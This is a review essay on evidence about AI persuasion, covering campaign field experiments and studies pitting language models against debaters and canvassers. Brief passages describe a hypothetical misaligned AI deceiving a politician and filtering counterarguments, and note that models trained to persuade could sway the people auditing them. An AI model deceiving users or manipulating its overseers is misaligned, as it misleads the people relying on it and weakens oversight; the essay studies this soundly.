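A model can harm users even when nobody is trying to persuade them. A user asks for advice, the model gives a confident but bad answer, and the user follows it. The harm comes from the model's unreliability, and the answer only has to sound good enough to act on. *Tailored to you* (2026) reviews evidence that people do act on such advice. In one study, participants reported following an AI's suggestions on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations with it. In another, people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. Users therefore don't follow all advice, but checking the justification gives them little protection against a model that can write a good one for almost any conclusion. The harm also depends on what people would have done otherwise, since friends and search engines give bad advice too.

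An official who trusts an AI adviser could pass its errors on to many others. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 forum post, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI says that a longtime human adviser is secretly undermining them. The AI has been right about many surprising things before, and ignoring it once turned out badly. Reports and colleagues seem to confirm the accusation, but their claims trace back to the same AI. The politician has no particular reason to doubt this accusation more than the AI's earlier claims.

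The post answers three objections. The first is that governments may adopt AI slowly, but the US defence secretary announced in January 2026 that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The second is that people may be stubborn, to which the post replies that they have a strong incentive to believe an adviser that usually helps them. The third is that the truth may come out, but the AI may choose which counterarguments the politician sees. A competing AI could expose the lie, though the post doubts that it would always try to or be in a position to.

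However, the post is about AI that outperforms people at every remote job and speeds up AI research a hundredfold. That AI is persuasive because it is extraordinarily competent, so the post doesn't show that an unreliable model would be dangerous. A model that often gave a politician bad advice would presumably lose their trust. A weaker version of the worry still applies, because a model can be a dependable adviser and a poor agent. A model that can't manage a month-long project might still summarize bills accurately for a year, and a busy official might stop checking the summaries.

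The same applies to overseers, the people who check an AI's work. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that AI systems with the wrong objectives could influence the people auditing them. This needn't involve a long-term plan. Barnes points out that training a model to persuade is easier than training it to explain correctly, because anyone can say whether an explanation convinced them, but it may take an expert to say whether it was right. A model trained to persuade could learn to write explanations that reviewers accept even when they should reject the work.

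### A charity appeal with and without autonomy

An experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues shows that a persuader may have to do little itself. Participants chatted with either Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The model's increase comes to about £325 in extra donations across the 1,528 people who talked to it.

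The model only wrote messages. The researchers chose the cause, recruited the participants and told the model to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. The study's software connected each participant to the chat, and the participants decided what to give. If the model had handled one conversation badly, the next would still have gone ahead. A dishonest operator could divide the work the same way and name a different recipient for the donations, and the model would need no more autonomy than it had in the experiment.

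An autonomous fundraiser would have to find its own donors, get access to the platforms they use, handle the money and keep going when something went wrong. An error in any of these jobs could end the operation, so an unreliable agent would probably fail. A reliable one would be more dangerous than the model in the experiment, partly because it would need fewer human helpers who might refuse or report it. It could also keep track of its donors and talk to them again. When the researchers gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, they found no detectable effect of the original conversations on donations, but a reliable agent could have followed up long before then.

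## The case that mass persuasion has small effects

Political campaigns have to find an audience, whereas the researchers supplied one for the model in the charity experiment. Experiments suggest that campaigns change few votes even when they reach voters, which political scientists call the minimal-effects view. This view dates back to studies of American voters in the 1940s. Many later reviews rejected it, but large randomised trials of real campaigns have since mostly supported it, at least for American general elections.

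### Receiving a message and accepting it

The political scientist John Zaller gave the best-known explanation in his 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A person has to receive a message, which means both coming across it and understanding it, before they can accept it. *The RAS Model*, a test of Zaller's theory on Canada's 1988 election, explains that reception depends mainly on how closely someone follows politics. According to *John Zaller's RAS Model*, a summary of the theory, people resist arguments that conflict with their political outlook only if they know enough to notice the conflict. People who follow politics therefore receive most messages but resist many of them, while the people who would be easiest to persuade often receive none.

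In an invented example, a campaign sends one message to a country made up of three equal-sized groups.

| Attention to politics | Share who receive the message | Shift among those who receive it | Average shift in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 1 point | 0.8 points |
| Medium | 40% | 5 points | 2.0 points |
| Low | 10% | 10 points | 1.0 point |

The message moves the country as a whole by about 1.3 points. If researchers paid a cross-section of the same country to read it, they would find an effect of 5.3 points, because their sample would include many inattentive people who would never otherwise have seen it. Multiplying 5.3 by the 43 per cent of the country that the message reaches gives 2.3 points, which is still well above the true figure because the people it reaches are disproportionately the ones it moves least.

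This example also leaves out the opponent's messages. Zaller (1991) extended the model to two opposing streams in *Information, Values, and Opinion*. If an opponent's message reached as many people and was equally persuasive, the two would cancel out on average.

In *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, written twenty years after the book, Zaller (2012) still defended its core model but thought he had exaggerated how much of public opinion political leaders can shape. One reason was Gabriel Lenz's finding that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues but give those positions little weight when they vote. Changing someone's answer to a question about tax may therefore not change their vote.

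### Forty-nine field experiments

The most thorough test of campaign persuasion is Kalla and Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2017), which combines 40 earlier studies of real campaigns with nine of their own. In the earlier studies, mail, phone calls, visits and advertisements in the last two months before a general election raised the share of voters supporting the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points, with a plausible range from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman's best guess is that campaign contact persuades about one voter in 800, and their most optimistic estimate is about one in 175.

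The earlier studies gave only a rough estimate of the effect of personal contact, which many researchers expected to work best. Kalla and Broockman therefore partnered with Working America, a group that sends canvassers door to door. Voters first completed a long online survey on many subjects. Canvassers later visited them, confirmed who had answered the door, and gave either a political pitch or an unrelated message. The researchers then surveyed the people reached in both groups. Because everyone in the comparison had spoken to a canvasser, the estimate was not diluted by voters the canvassers had failed to reach.

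Four experiments that measured opinions in the last two months of the 2016 campaign found that persuasive messages had no detectable effect. The average effect was equivalent to about a quarter of a percentage point in the wrong direction, with a margin of error of around two points. People heard the messages but did not accept them, so scarce attention can't be the whole explanation for minimal effects.

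Bad canvassing is an unlikely explanation too, because the same organization raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor. Opponents' messages can't explain the result either. Opponents didn't know which voters were in which group, so their replies should have reached both groups equally. Most voters in these races had received no other persuasive visit, so they probably weren't ignoring the canvassers the way a voter might ignore a leaflet after receiving a hundred.

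However, the experiments measure only the effect of one more contact from a campaign, and several contacts might add up to an effect that a single visit doesn't show. They also don't measure how many votes a candidate would gain by taking a more popular position.

### Advertisements in 2016 and 2020

Even people who watch campaign advertisements barely change their opinions. For *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 experiments on 49 advertisements with 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, they randomly assigned people to watch campaign advertisements or one for car insurance, and surveyed them immediately afterwards. On average, an advertisement changed opinions of the candidate by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100.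 Its effect on voting intentions was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Coppock and colleagues found little sign that their small average effect hid large effects on particular people, or a few very effective advertisements among many useless ones. Democrats, Republicans and independents responded similarly, and attacks worked about as well as praise. The largest weekly estimate in the intended direction was 0.43 points, according to the *Errata on Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, but with samples of only 1,000 or 2,000 people a week, chance would produce a few estimates that large. An AI system that tests thousands of messages gains little if the best message is hardly better than the average one. However, all 49 advertisements came from professionals with a similar style, so a very different kind of message might still do better.

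Critics also complain that showing people one advertisement is too weak a test. A pollster compared such experiments to giving one group a single potato chip and then checking everyone's health. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) tested much heavier exposure. In the eight months before the 2020 election, the left-leaning group Acronym spent $8.9 million on online advertisements against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in five closely contested states. It showed them to a randomly chosen group of voters, who saw the advertisements an average of 754 times, and withheld them from another group. The researchers then checked official records to see who had voted.

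Overall turnout didn't change, but turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 among those who leaned towards Trump. A campaign would welcome that difference, but producing it cost $4.46 per targeted voter, according to the *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*. The records don't show whom people voted for, so the trial answers the potato-chip complaint for turnout but not for persuasion.

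Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied voting in *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram*. For the six weeks before the 2020 US election, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of a randomly chosen group in a trial of 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 political ads a week. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarization, turnout or opinions of the candidates. The data rule out an effect on Trump's favourability larger than 0.024 standard deviations, which would be 0.6 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

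This finding is about the campaigns that ran, which mostly weren't trying to convert anyone. Of the presidential advertisements that Facebook users saw, 46 per cent were meant to raise donations and 26 per cent to persuade. Most were shown to the party's own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer political advertisements than people who had made up their minds. The trial also doesn't rule out that advertising was worth buying, since its results are compatible with as many as 30 net votes per $1,000 (a voter who switches sides counts as two). For comparison, Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate of six votes per $1,000 for television.

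The effect of television advertising on election results is less settled. The New Republic's *Do political ads even work* quotes three political scientists, including Vavreck, who admit to "significant limitations" in what anyone knows about it. Campaigns rarely agree to stop advertising so that researchers can measure the effect.

### Why so few votes move

Party loyalty is probably the main reason persuasion has small effects in general elections. The ballot lists each candidate's party, and most voters need no other information to choose. American voters' opinions on issues have also come to match their party more closely, so a Democrat who learns more about the Republican candidate's policies is likely to find more reasons to vote Democratic. Kalla and Broockman argue that new information would now draw few voters away from their party.

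Competing messages make persuasion harder. By the last weeks of a campaign, people have heard both sides' main arguments in the news. People who care have kept the points they find convincing, and anyone who hasn't absorbed an argument after weeks of coverage is unlikely to do so because a canvasser repeats it.

Campaigns can sometimes persuade people earlier, before they have heard most of the arguments, but the effect fades. Three campaigns that Kalla and Broockman examined show this pattern. The figures are percentage-point effects on support for a candidate, and those for Ohio are approximate conversions from a broader measure of support.

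| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Contact close to the election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Television advertisements for a governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Mailers in state legislative races | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.1 |
| Canvassing for an Ohio Senate candidate | 6 | −0.1 | −0.8 |

None of the figures in the last two columns is distinguishable from zero. The effect of the television advertisements had disappeared within a week.

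The third step of Zaller's model helps explain this. According to a summary in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people answer a survey question by averaging the considerations that come to mind at that moment. An argument they heard ten minutes ago comes to mind easily. A month later it is harder to recall among everything else they have heard, so they may give their old answer even though they never decided that the argument was wrong.

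There is less evidence on timing than on average effects. Kalla and Broockman found only four studies, including two of their own, that let them follow early persuasion over time. Coppock and colleagues tested some advertisements in different weeks and found that each worked about equally well each time, but the effects were so small that a decline would have been hard to detect.

### Where persuasion works better

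If party loyalty is what makes votes hard to change, persuasion should be easier where party labels don't help voters choose. Ballot measures, in which citizens vote directly on a policy, fit this prediction. Across the studies that Kalla and Broockman collected, campaign contact moved votes on these measures by an average of 3.2 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 5.0. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to one party, the average effect was larger, at 4.5 points, but the evidence is less certain, with a range of −1.4 to 10.4. Coppock and colleagues even found slightly larger effects on candidates' favourability in the general election than in the primaries, though the difference could be due to chance.

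In one of Kalla and Broockman's experiments in North Carolina, canvassers talked to voters about the presidential and Senate races, then left leaflets about two others. The leaflets raised support by roughly 9 points in a state supreme court race, where the ballot named no parties, and by 3 or 4 points in the governor's race, though only the first estimate was distinguishable from zero. Most people probably know little about judicial candidates, so one leaflet may be much of what they hear about them.

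Early results for chatbots look similar. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments in which conversations about the 2024 presidential election moved support for a candidate by 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale. Conversations about a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs moved opinions by more than 10 points. In the presidential race, the chatbots did better than an average advertisement, but they too were far more persuasive on an unfamiliar question without a party label.

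The best-known exception is deep canvassing, in which a canvasser spends much of the conversation listening and invites the voter to connect the issue with their own experience. Before they found no effects in general elections, Broockman and Kalla reported large and lasting effects from such conversations about LGBTQ rights, according to HuffPost's *Traditional Campaign Tactics Are Basically A Waste Of Time, New Study Concludes*. The conversations took about ten minutes and the effects lasted at least three months, according to a news article reposted on the Clyburn for Congress website.

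It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the technique and how much from the subject, since the canvassers weren't asking people to abandon their party's candidate. A later result suggests the technique may not be essential. Chen and colleagues based their chatbot's instructions on training materials from this line of research, and told it to listen actively, show vulnerability and acknowledge people's emotions. On tuition fees for undocumented immigrants, it was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher telling a personal story, even though a video can't listen. But a typed chat with a machine may lose much of what makes a good doorstep conversation work.

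Campaigns can also get better results by finding the few people who are open to persuasion. Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to see which kinds of voters responded, and then concentrated on them. Kalla and Broockman report in *What campaigns need to know* that in one state this produced an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race, compared with targeting by polls and intuition. The follow-up studies compared changes over time instead of randomly assigning voters, so this figure is less certain than the null results. The approach didn't work in every election, and it took a lot of money and skill. If a chatbot could run the same experiments cheaply, more campaigns might be able to use this approach.

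A small effect can still decide a close race. Suppose that 5 million people vote in a state and one candidate leads by 10,000 votes. If the other campaign contacted every voter and persuaded one in 800 to switch to its side, 6,250 people would switch. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the margin would change by 12,500 and the result would flip. In *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock makes the same point about the small effects of advertising. But the campaign would have to reach everyone, the opponent could do the same, and an effect of one in 800 is indistinguishable from no effect.

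### Attention as the bottleneck for AI

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, applies much of this reasoning to chatbots in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He accepts that models can persuade, citing the British experiments in which conversations moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. He compares this shift to someone walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part, and says that getting someone's attention is difficult and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these difficulties to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, including good uses such as talking people out of conspiracy theories.

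Chen and colleagues point out that experiments with paid participants can't test the first bottleneck. A campaign can buy an advertisement between two videos more easily than it can get someone who dislikes politics to spend ten minutes typing to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots may cost less per persuaded voter than ordinary campaigning, but are much harder to use on a large scale.

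The evidence for Simon's second bottleneck is stronger in general elections than elsewhere. Most of the AI experiments ask about policies, on which people's views are often less settled than their views of presidential candidates. Many of the harms people worry about don't involve elections. Someone deciding whether to trust a financial adviser has no party label to rely on and may hear only one side, so a voter's resistance to campaign leaflets is weak evidence that they would resist a fraudster.

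The case for small effects assumes that a persuader must first win people's attention, which would no longer be true if people came to chatbots of their own accord. In the invented country above, everyone would then receive the message, and the average shift would rise from 1.3 points to 5.3 even though the message was no more convincing. Most of the increase would come from the inattentive third, whom campaigns rarely reach. Chen and colleagues therefore expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots, although they judged it small in 2025.

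However, people who use a chatbot won't necessarily listen to it argue about politics. Someone who opens it to plan a holiday may close it if it starts praising a candidate. A campaign also doesn't control the conversation unless it runs the chatbot or can influence the company that does, so voluntary use would give more power to chatbot companies than to campaigns.

The other premises could still hold. The voters who opened their doors to Working America received the message too, but their party loyalty held. But regular use could weaken some of the other barriers to persuasion. A chatbot could renew an effect before it fades, as Barnes argued, and a person who asks it about an unfamiliar ballot measure may not look for a second opinion.

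## Whether language models out-persuade people

The obstacles that hold back campaigns affect human and machine persuaders alike, so they don't show which is better at changing the mind of someone who is already listening. In experiments up to early 2025, models and people were about equally persuasive. In most of the larger experiments since then, models have been more persuasive, and by 2026 they were beating champion debaters. Better models probably explain part of the change, but the human persuasion they were compared with also changed. Depending on the study, it was a short written message, a crowd worker who could earn a bonus, a campaign video or a professional who could win £1,000.

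### Parity in the early studies

The main evidence that language models are about as persuasive as people is a December 2025 meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues. They screened 112 records, kept seven studies with 17,422 participants, and extracted twelve estimates of the difference in persuasiveness between a model and a human. On average the models were ahead by 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.05 behind to 0.09 ahead. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, the average lead would be half a point.

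The twelve estimates varied much more than chance would produce, and they come from very different contests. Seven compare single written messages, and in five of those the model was GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Two more, which supplied nearly half of all participants, come from the 2025 Yale experiments, in which the chatbot's rival was a recorded video. In the remaining three, a model and a live human held the same kind of conversation. Two of these are from an experiment with GPT-4 by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, and the third is from a quiz experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025). *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, which reports the quiz experiment, points out that human persuaders in earlier studies, including Salvi's own, usually had no financial reason to succeed.

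Tests of single messages also miss much of what a model can do. In a 2025 study of British adults by Hackenburg and colleagues, GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a static message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive. Human persuaders may also do better in conversation, so these figures don't show that the format favours models over people.

The meta-analysis only weakly supports Tadepalli's reading of it, which is that results depend on the model, the format and the topic. That may well be true, and it would explain why the newest models pull ahead in live conversation. But the relevant calculation fits five factors to only twelve estimates, and it ranks GPT-3 above GPT-4 and GPT-4 above the newer Claude models. Hölbling and colleagues themselves warn that it may be fitting noise. Their literature search also ended in May 2025, so the better evidence comes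 from later experiments.

### Crowd workers with a bonus

In the quiz experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people through Prolific and made 888 of them quiz takers, who earned more for correct answers. Each answered ten two-option questions involving trivia, illusions or forecasts of future events. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the researchers told the persuader whether to argue for the right or wrong answer, in an instruction the quiz taker couldn't see. The human persuaders were ordinary crowd workers who could earn a bonus when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. When Hackenburg and colleagues later copied this payment scheme, they paid £12 an hour and gave the top tenth of persuaders an extra £10.

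Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader argued for 67.5 per cent of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9 per cent of the time when it was a human. Both figures overstate the persuaders' influence, because people would often have picked the same answer anyway. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70 per cent right. Accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that when Claude argued for the right answer and 7.8 points higher when a human did. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy fell by 15.1 points with Claude, about twice the 7.8-point drop with a human.

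The contest favored Claude in some ways. The rules banned web searches, so the human persuaders had to argue about obscure facts from memory, while Claude was trained on far more trivia than any person has read. The humans also typed only about 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. The small bonus may not have motivated them to try very hard.

A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, only partly repeated the result. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so the researchers compared DeepSeek with those from the first experiment, using only the question types common to both. Quiz takers went along with DeepSeek 62.6 per cent of the time and with humans 59.3 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek was clearly ahead only when it argued for wrong answers, possibly because quiz takers already got most questions right, which left little room for an honest persuader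 to help.

Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, by roughly one point per question, from about 13 points at the start to about 4 by the tenth question. The decline came mainly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who stayed at least 80 per cent confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it agreed with Claude less often afterwards, 60.5 per cent of the time instead of 72.6. When a human persuader failed in the same way, quiz takers trusted that person about as much as before. Ten questions were enough for people to notice that Claude was unreliable and discount what it told them, which is an exception to the idea that people forgive a persuader's mistakes in conversation. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance.

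### Voters and campaign advertisements

The best-known study of voters had no human persuaders. Lin and colleagues randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, an article from the American think tank AEI, reports that about six minutes with the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That was roughly four times the average effect of traditional advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. The effects were larger when the team repeated the experiment during the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland.

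The figure for advertisements came from other researchers' experiments, with different participants and a different procedure. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) argue in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that this makes such comparisons a weak guide. The benchmark is also low, because the 2016 advertisements that Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested barely moved opinions. A persuader can be several times more effective and still change few votes.

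Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots with a video advertisement in an experiment on 12,988 people, recruited through Prolific in August 2025. Some of those assigned to the immigration topic watched a 30-to-60-second video in which a human advocate argued that illegal immigrants should be able to pay in-state college tuition. Others chatted with one of four models, and a third group watched a video unrelated to politics. The advocate's video raised support for the policy by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. The chatbots' effects ranged from 18.8 points for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.

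The second topic was a $15 minimum wage, which the persuaders argued against. For this topic, a technical fault replaced the advertisement with a blank page, so Chen and colleagues used an estimate from their 2025 study, adjusted for differences between the two samples. This gave the advertisement an effect of 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. In November 2025 they tested newer models on another 6,157 people but left out the human comparison, reasoning that older models had already outperformed it. They conclude that seven frontier models outperform standard campaign advertisements, but they compared only four of the seven with an advertisement in the same experiment, and on only one issue.

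Chen and colleagues also conclude that gains in general capability have made models much more persuasive. Their 2025 study, which tested an older Claude model, found no clear difference between chatbots and advertisements. On the tuition question, its chatbot raised support by about 13 points, compared with 20 for the newer models. The two studies differed in other ways, but this increase is consistent with their explanation. The November experiment can't show whether the newest models improved further, because everyone in it started out on the opposite side from the chatbot, which wasn't true in August.

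An advertisement and a chatbot also make different demands on the viewer. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words over seven turns, about four times as many as a speaker can fit into a minute. Campaigns would reasonably want to know which format persuades more people, whatever the reason. But a chatbot's advantage over a one-minute video doesn't show that it would persuade better than the person in the video if that person had ten minutes and could reply.

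### Champions and professionals

Hackenburg and colleagues, mostly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, gave skilled people that chance in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments involved 295 human persuaders and 6,923 people to persuade. The first three measured attitudes, and the fourth was the charity appeal for Save the Children.

The first three followed the standard procedure. Participants rated British policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of up to ten rounds. A website randomly matched everyone outside the control group with either an AI or a human persuader who was logged in and waiting. Participants didn't know which they had.

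The human persuaders came from four sources. The first was a representative sample of 132 British crowd workers. To find more persuasive people, the researchers ran a four-round knockout tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 crowd workers held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of participants. Of the most persuasive tenth, 87 joined the main experiment.

The third group was 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and eleven continental champions. They voted to use the ten policy positions they expected to argue best, and had three weeks' notice. For a later experiment, the researchers hired 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 persuasive conversations at work.

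| Human persuaders | Basic pay per hour | Extra money for success | Preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 | £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | £24 | Prizes of £250 to £1,000, plus about £8 per conversation | 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 | The same prizes, plus about £8.50 per conversation | 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
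| Professional canvassers | £140 | The same prizes | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The models moved opinions by about 13 points on average. They were more persuasive than people on all ten issues, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. The margin of error on each lead is around 1.5 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain any of them.

Selection and training made people more persuasive. The tournament winners were about 50% more persuasive than random crowd workers, and the debaters did slightly better than the winners. However, the canvassers' long experience gave them no visible advantage over the tournament winners, who were amateurs. Perhaps doorstep skills don't carry over to typing, or perhaps canvassers learn less from practice than one would expect, since they rarely find out whether they changed anyone's mind.

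The researchers then tried to help the debaters catch up with the AI. Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also review their old conversations, see how far each had shifted the other person's view, and check what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation.

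The debaters' persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which may have been chance. The AI's lead over them narrowed from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 6.0 is higher than the table's 4.6 because it compares the debaters only with the AI in their own experiment, where the AI did better than its overall average.) The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters.

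### How fair was the contest?

The models had the help of instructions to provide a lot of information, which Hackenburg's earlier research had found to be the most effective strategy for changing attitudes. The debaters saw those instructions only during the coaching, though it isn't clear that knowing the strategy sooner would have helped them much. In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or careful listening than on facts, and these conversations were about as persuasive as the fact-heavy ones.

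The website was probably a bigger handicap. It blocked copying and pasting, which stopped people from pasting in AI-written text but also from using arguments they had written beforehand. They also couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A campaign's text-message team would have prepared answers to paste in. The models' main strengths seem to have been speed and volume, so these restrictions may have made their lead look larger than it would be against such a team.

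Another objection is that the people being persuaded were paid volunteers. That probably makes every persuader look more effective. The models' lead would shrink among other people only if they resisted AI more than they resisted humans. Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign of this among their participants. The lead was statistically clear in 45 of the 49 demographic, political and psychological groups they examined, and it held among first-time participants. But none of these people knew when they were talking to an AI. The researchers cite evidence that labelling written messages as AI-generated doesn't make them less persuasive, but knowingly talking to an AI for ten minutes might be different.

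The human persuaders were also strangers. People often change their minds because of a friend or a doctor whose judgement they trust, and Hackenburg and colleagues accept that a model's lead over strangers may not extend to trusted people. This matters less for election campaigns, which mostly send strangers anyway, than for predictions that AI will displace the people who influence us in everyday life. To displace them, a model would have to compete with a spouse, or become a trusted companion itself, as Barnes imagined.

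No experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians took part. They might do better, but the canvassers' results are a reason not to assume so. People in these jobs also choose whom to approach and when to drop a weak prospect, and a salesperson may spend months on a single customer. The experiment couldn't measure any of this because it assigned partners at random and ended after ten rounds.

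### Whether voice changes the picture

The most obvious limit is that all these conversations took place in text. People have had far more practice at talking than at typing arguments to strangers, and a warm voice might make them more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues mention recent studies that give some reason to doubt that speaking would help much. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text, and another found that skilled, non-judgemental listening added nothing to the persuasive effect of a video conversation.

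In a study published in *PNAS*, Ethan Busby, a political scientist at Brigham Young University, and his colleagues had an AI phone about 4,300 American adults and argue with them about either defence spending or aid to the poor (Dolan, December 2026, *Researchers used AI phone calls to test whether male voices are more politically persuasive*). A survey company had recruited the participants in May and June 2025. Before the call, they answered three questions on each subject, such as whether the spending does more harm or good, and the researchers combined the answers into a score.

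*Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Век, describes calls of two or three minutes in which GPT-4o spoke with one of 14 synthetic voices. The AI asked for the person's opinion and then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI. On average, their answers moved towards the AI's side, and they moved further on defence than on aid to the poor.

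The researchers mainly wanted to know whether male voices persuade better than female ones, and overall they didn't. *The Sound of Persuasion*, the team's own summary, reports that female voices lost some persuasiveness when they argued for positions that clash with gender stereotypes. Век notes that this result comes from an exploratory subgroup analysis and needs further testing.

Every caller in the study was an AI, so the study can't show whether models are more persuasive than people on the telephone. It does show that AI can persuade by phone as well as in typed chats, and that it can do so in a couple of minutes with people who know they will be talking to a machine.

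Speech would probably reduce the models' lead. In the text experiments, the AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply, which would take about two minutes to say aloud. A two- or three-minute phone call has room for roughly one such reply, even if the other person barely speaks. If the models won largely by saying more in the same time, a model that can talk no faster than a human might be no more persuasive than a human. Testing this would require skilled human callers to make the same calls.

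### Which kind of superhuman?

The models had nearly three times the persuasive effect of randomly chosen crowd workers. The results easily meet the weakest of the four possible definitions of "superhuman" persuasion, which is persuading better than the average person.

They are also strong evidence that models beat the best experts, at least in text conversations with strangers about policy. Tadepalli describes the losing side as "the best humans we can find", which is fair if it means the best people the researchers could find, who may not be the best there are. Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether any individuals matched the AI even though their group didn't. They made 318 estimates of individual persuasiveness, counting the coached debaters twice, and none was above the AI's average. The best persuader, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, 4.0 points below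 the AI's.

That search could have missed an exceptional person. The random crowd workers held about eight conversations each and the coached debaters about 25, so a few unusually stubborn or agreeable partners could change anyone's result a lot. To allow for this, the researchers moved each person's estimate towards their group's average, which makes outliers harder to spot. But even without the adjustment, only three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's average. Chance would have produced about 16 if everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

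The researchers found no measurable differences in skill among the debaters. This may be because typed conversations with strangers leave little room for exceptional human talent. If so, a famously persuasive politician might not have stood out either, and beating everyone in this format would be weaker evidence about formats where talent matters more.

These experiments do not support the third meaning, being better than any human could be, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI once it had to write at their pace.

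The AI converted more people than its average lead might suggest. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent ended up supporting it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. But the results don't show that models can persuade almost anyone of almost anything. About half of the opponents didn't end up supporting the position, even though debaters had chosen positions they expected to argue well and participants had nothing to lose by changing sides. In the quiz, where a wrong answer cost money, people chose the false answer that Claude was pushing less than half the time.

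## What makes the models persuasive

The leading explanation for why the models persuade better than people is that the models present many factual claims very quickly. Researchers measure this as claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The idea comes mainly from the 2025 experiments on British adults, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues.

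### Size, training and instructions

Hackenburg and colleagues compared several ways of making a model more persuasive. The table shows how much each added to the persuasive effect on a 0 to 100 scale. The average effect across their conditions was 9.4 points.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in pretraining | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
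| A reward model that picks the best reply, with open models | 2.3 |
| The same, with companies' finished models | 0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations, with open models | 0.3 (possibly chance) |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |

The effect of size is clearest among open models that the researchers had trained in the same way for ordinary conversation. Among models that companies had post-trained by their own methods, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. OpenAI released the two versions of GPT-4o seven months apart. They were thought to be the same size, and outsiders don't know what OpenAI changed, but they differed more in persuasiveness than the trend would predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

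The reward model raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with little computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the system still used a large model to choose the small one's responses.

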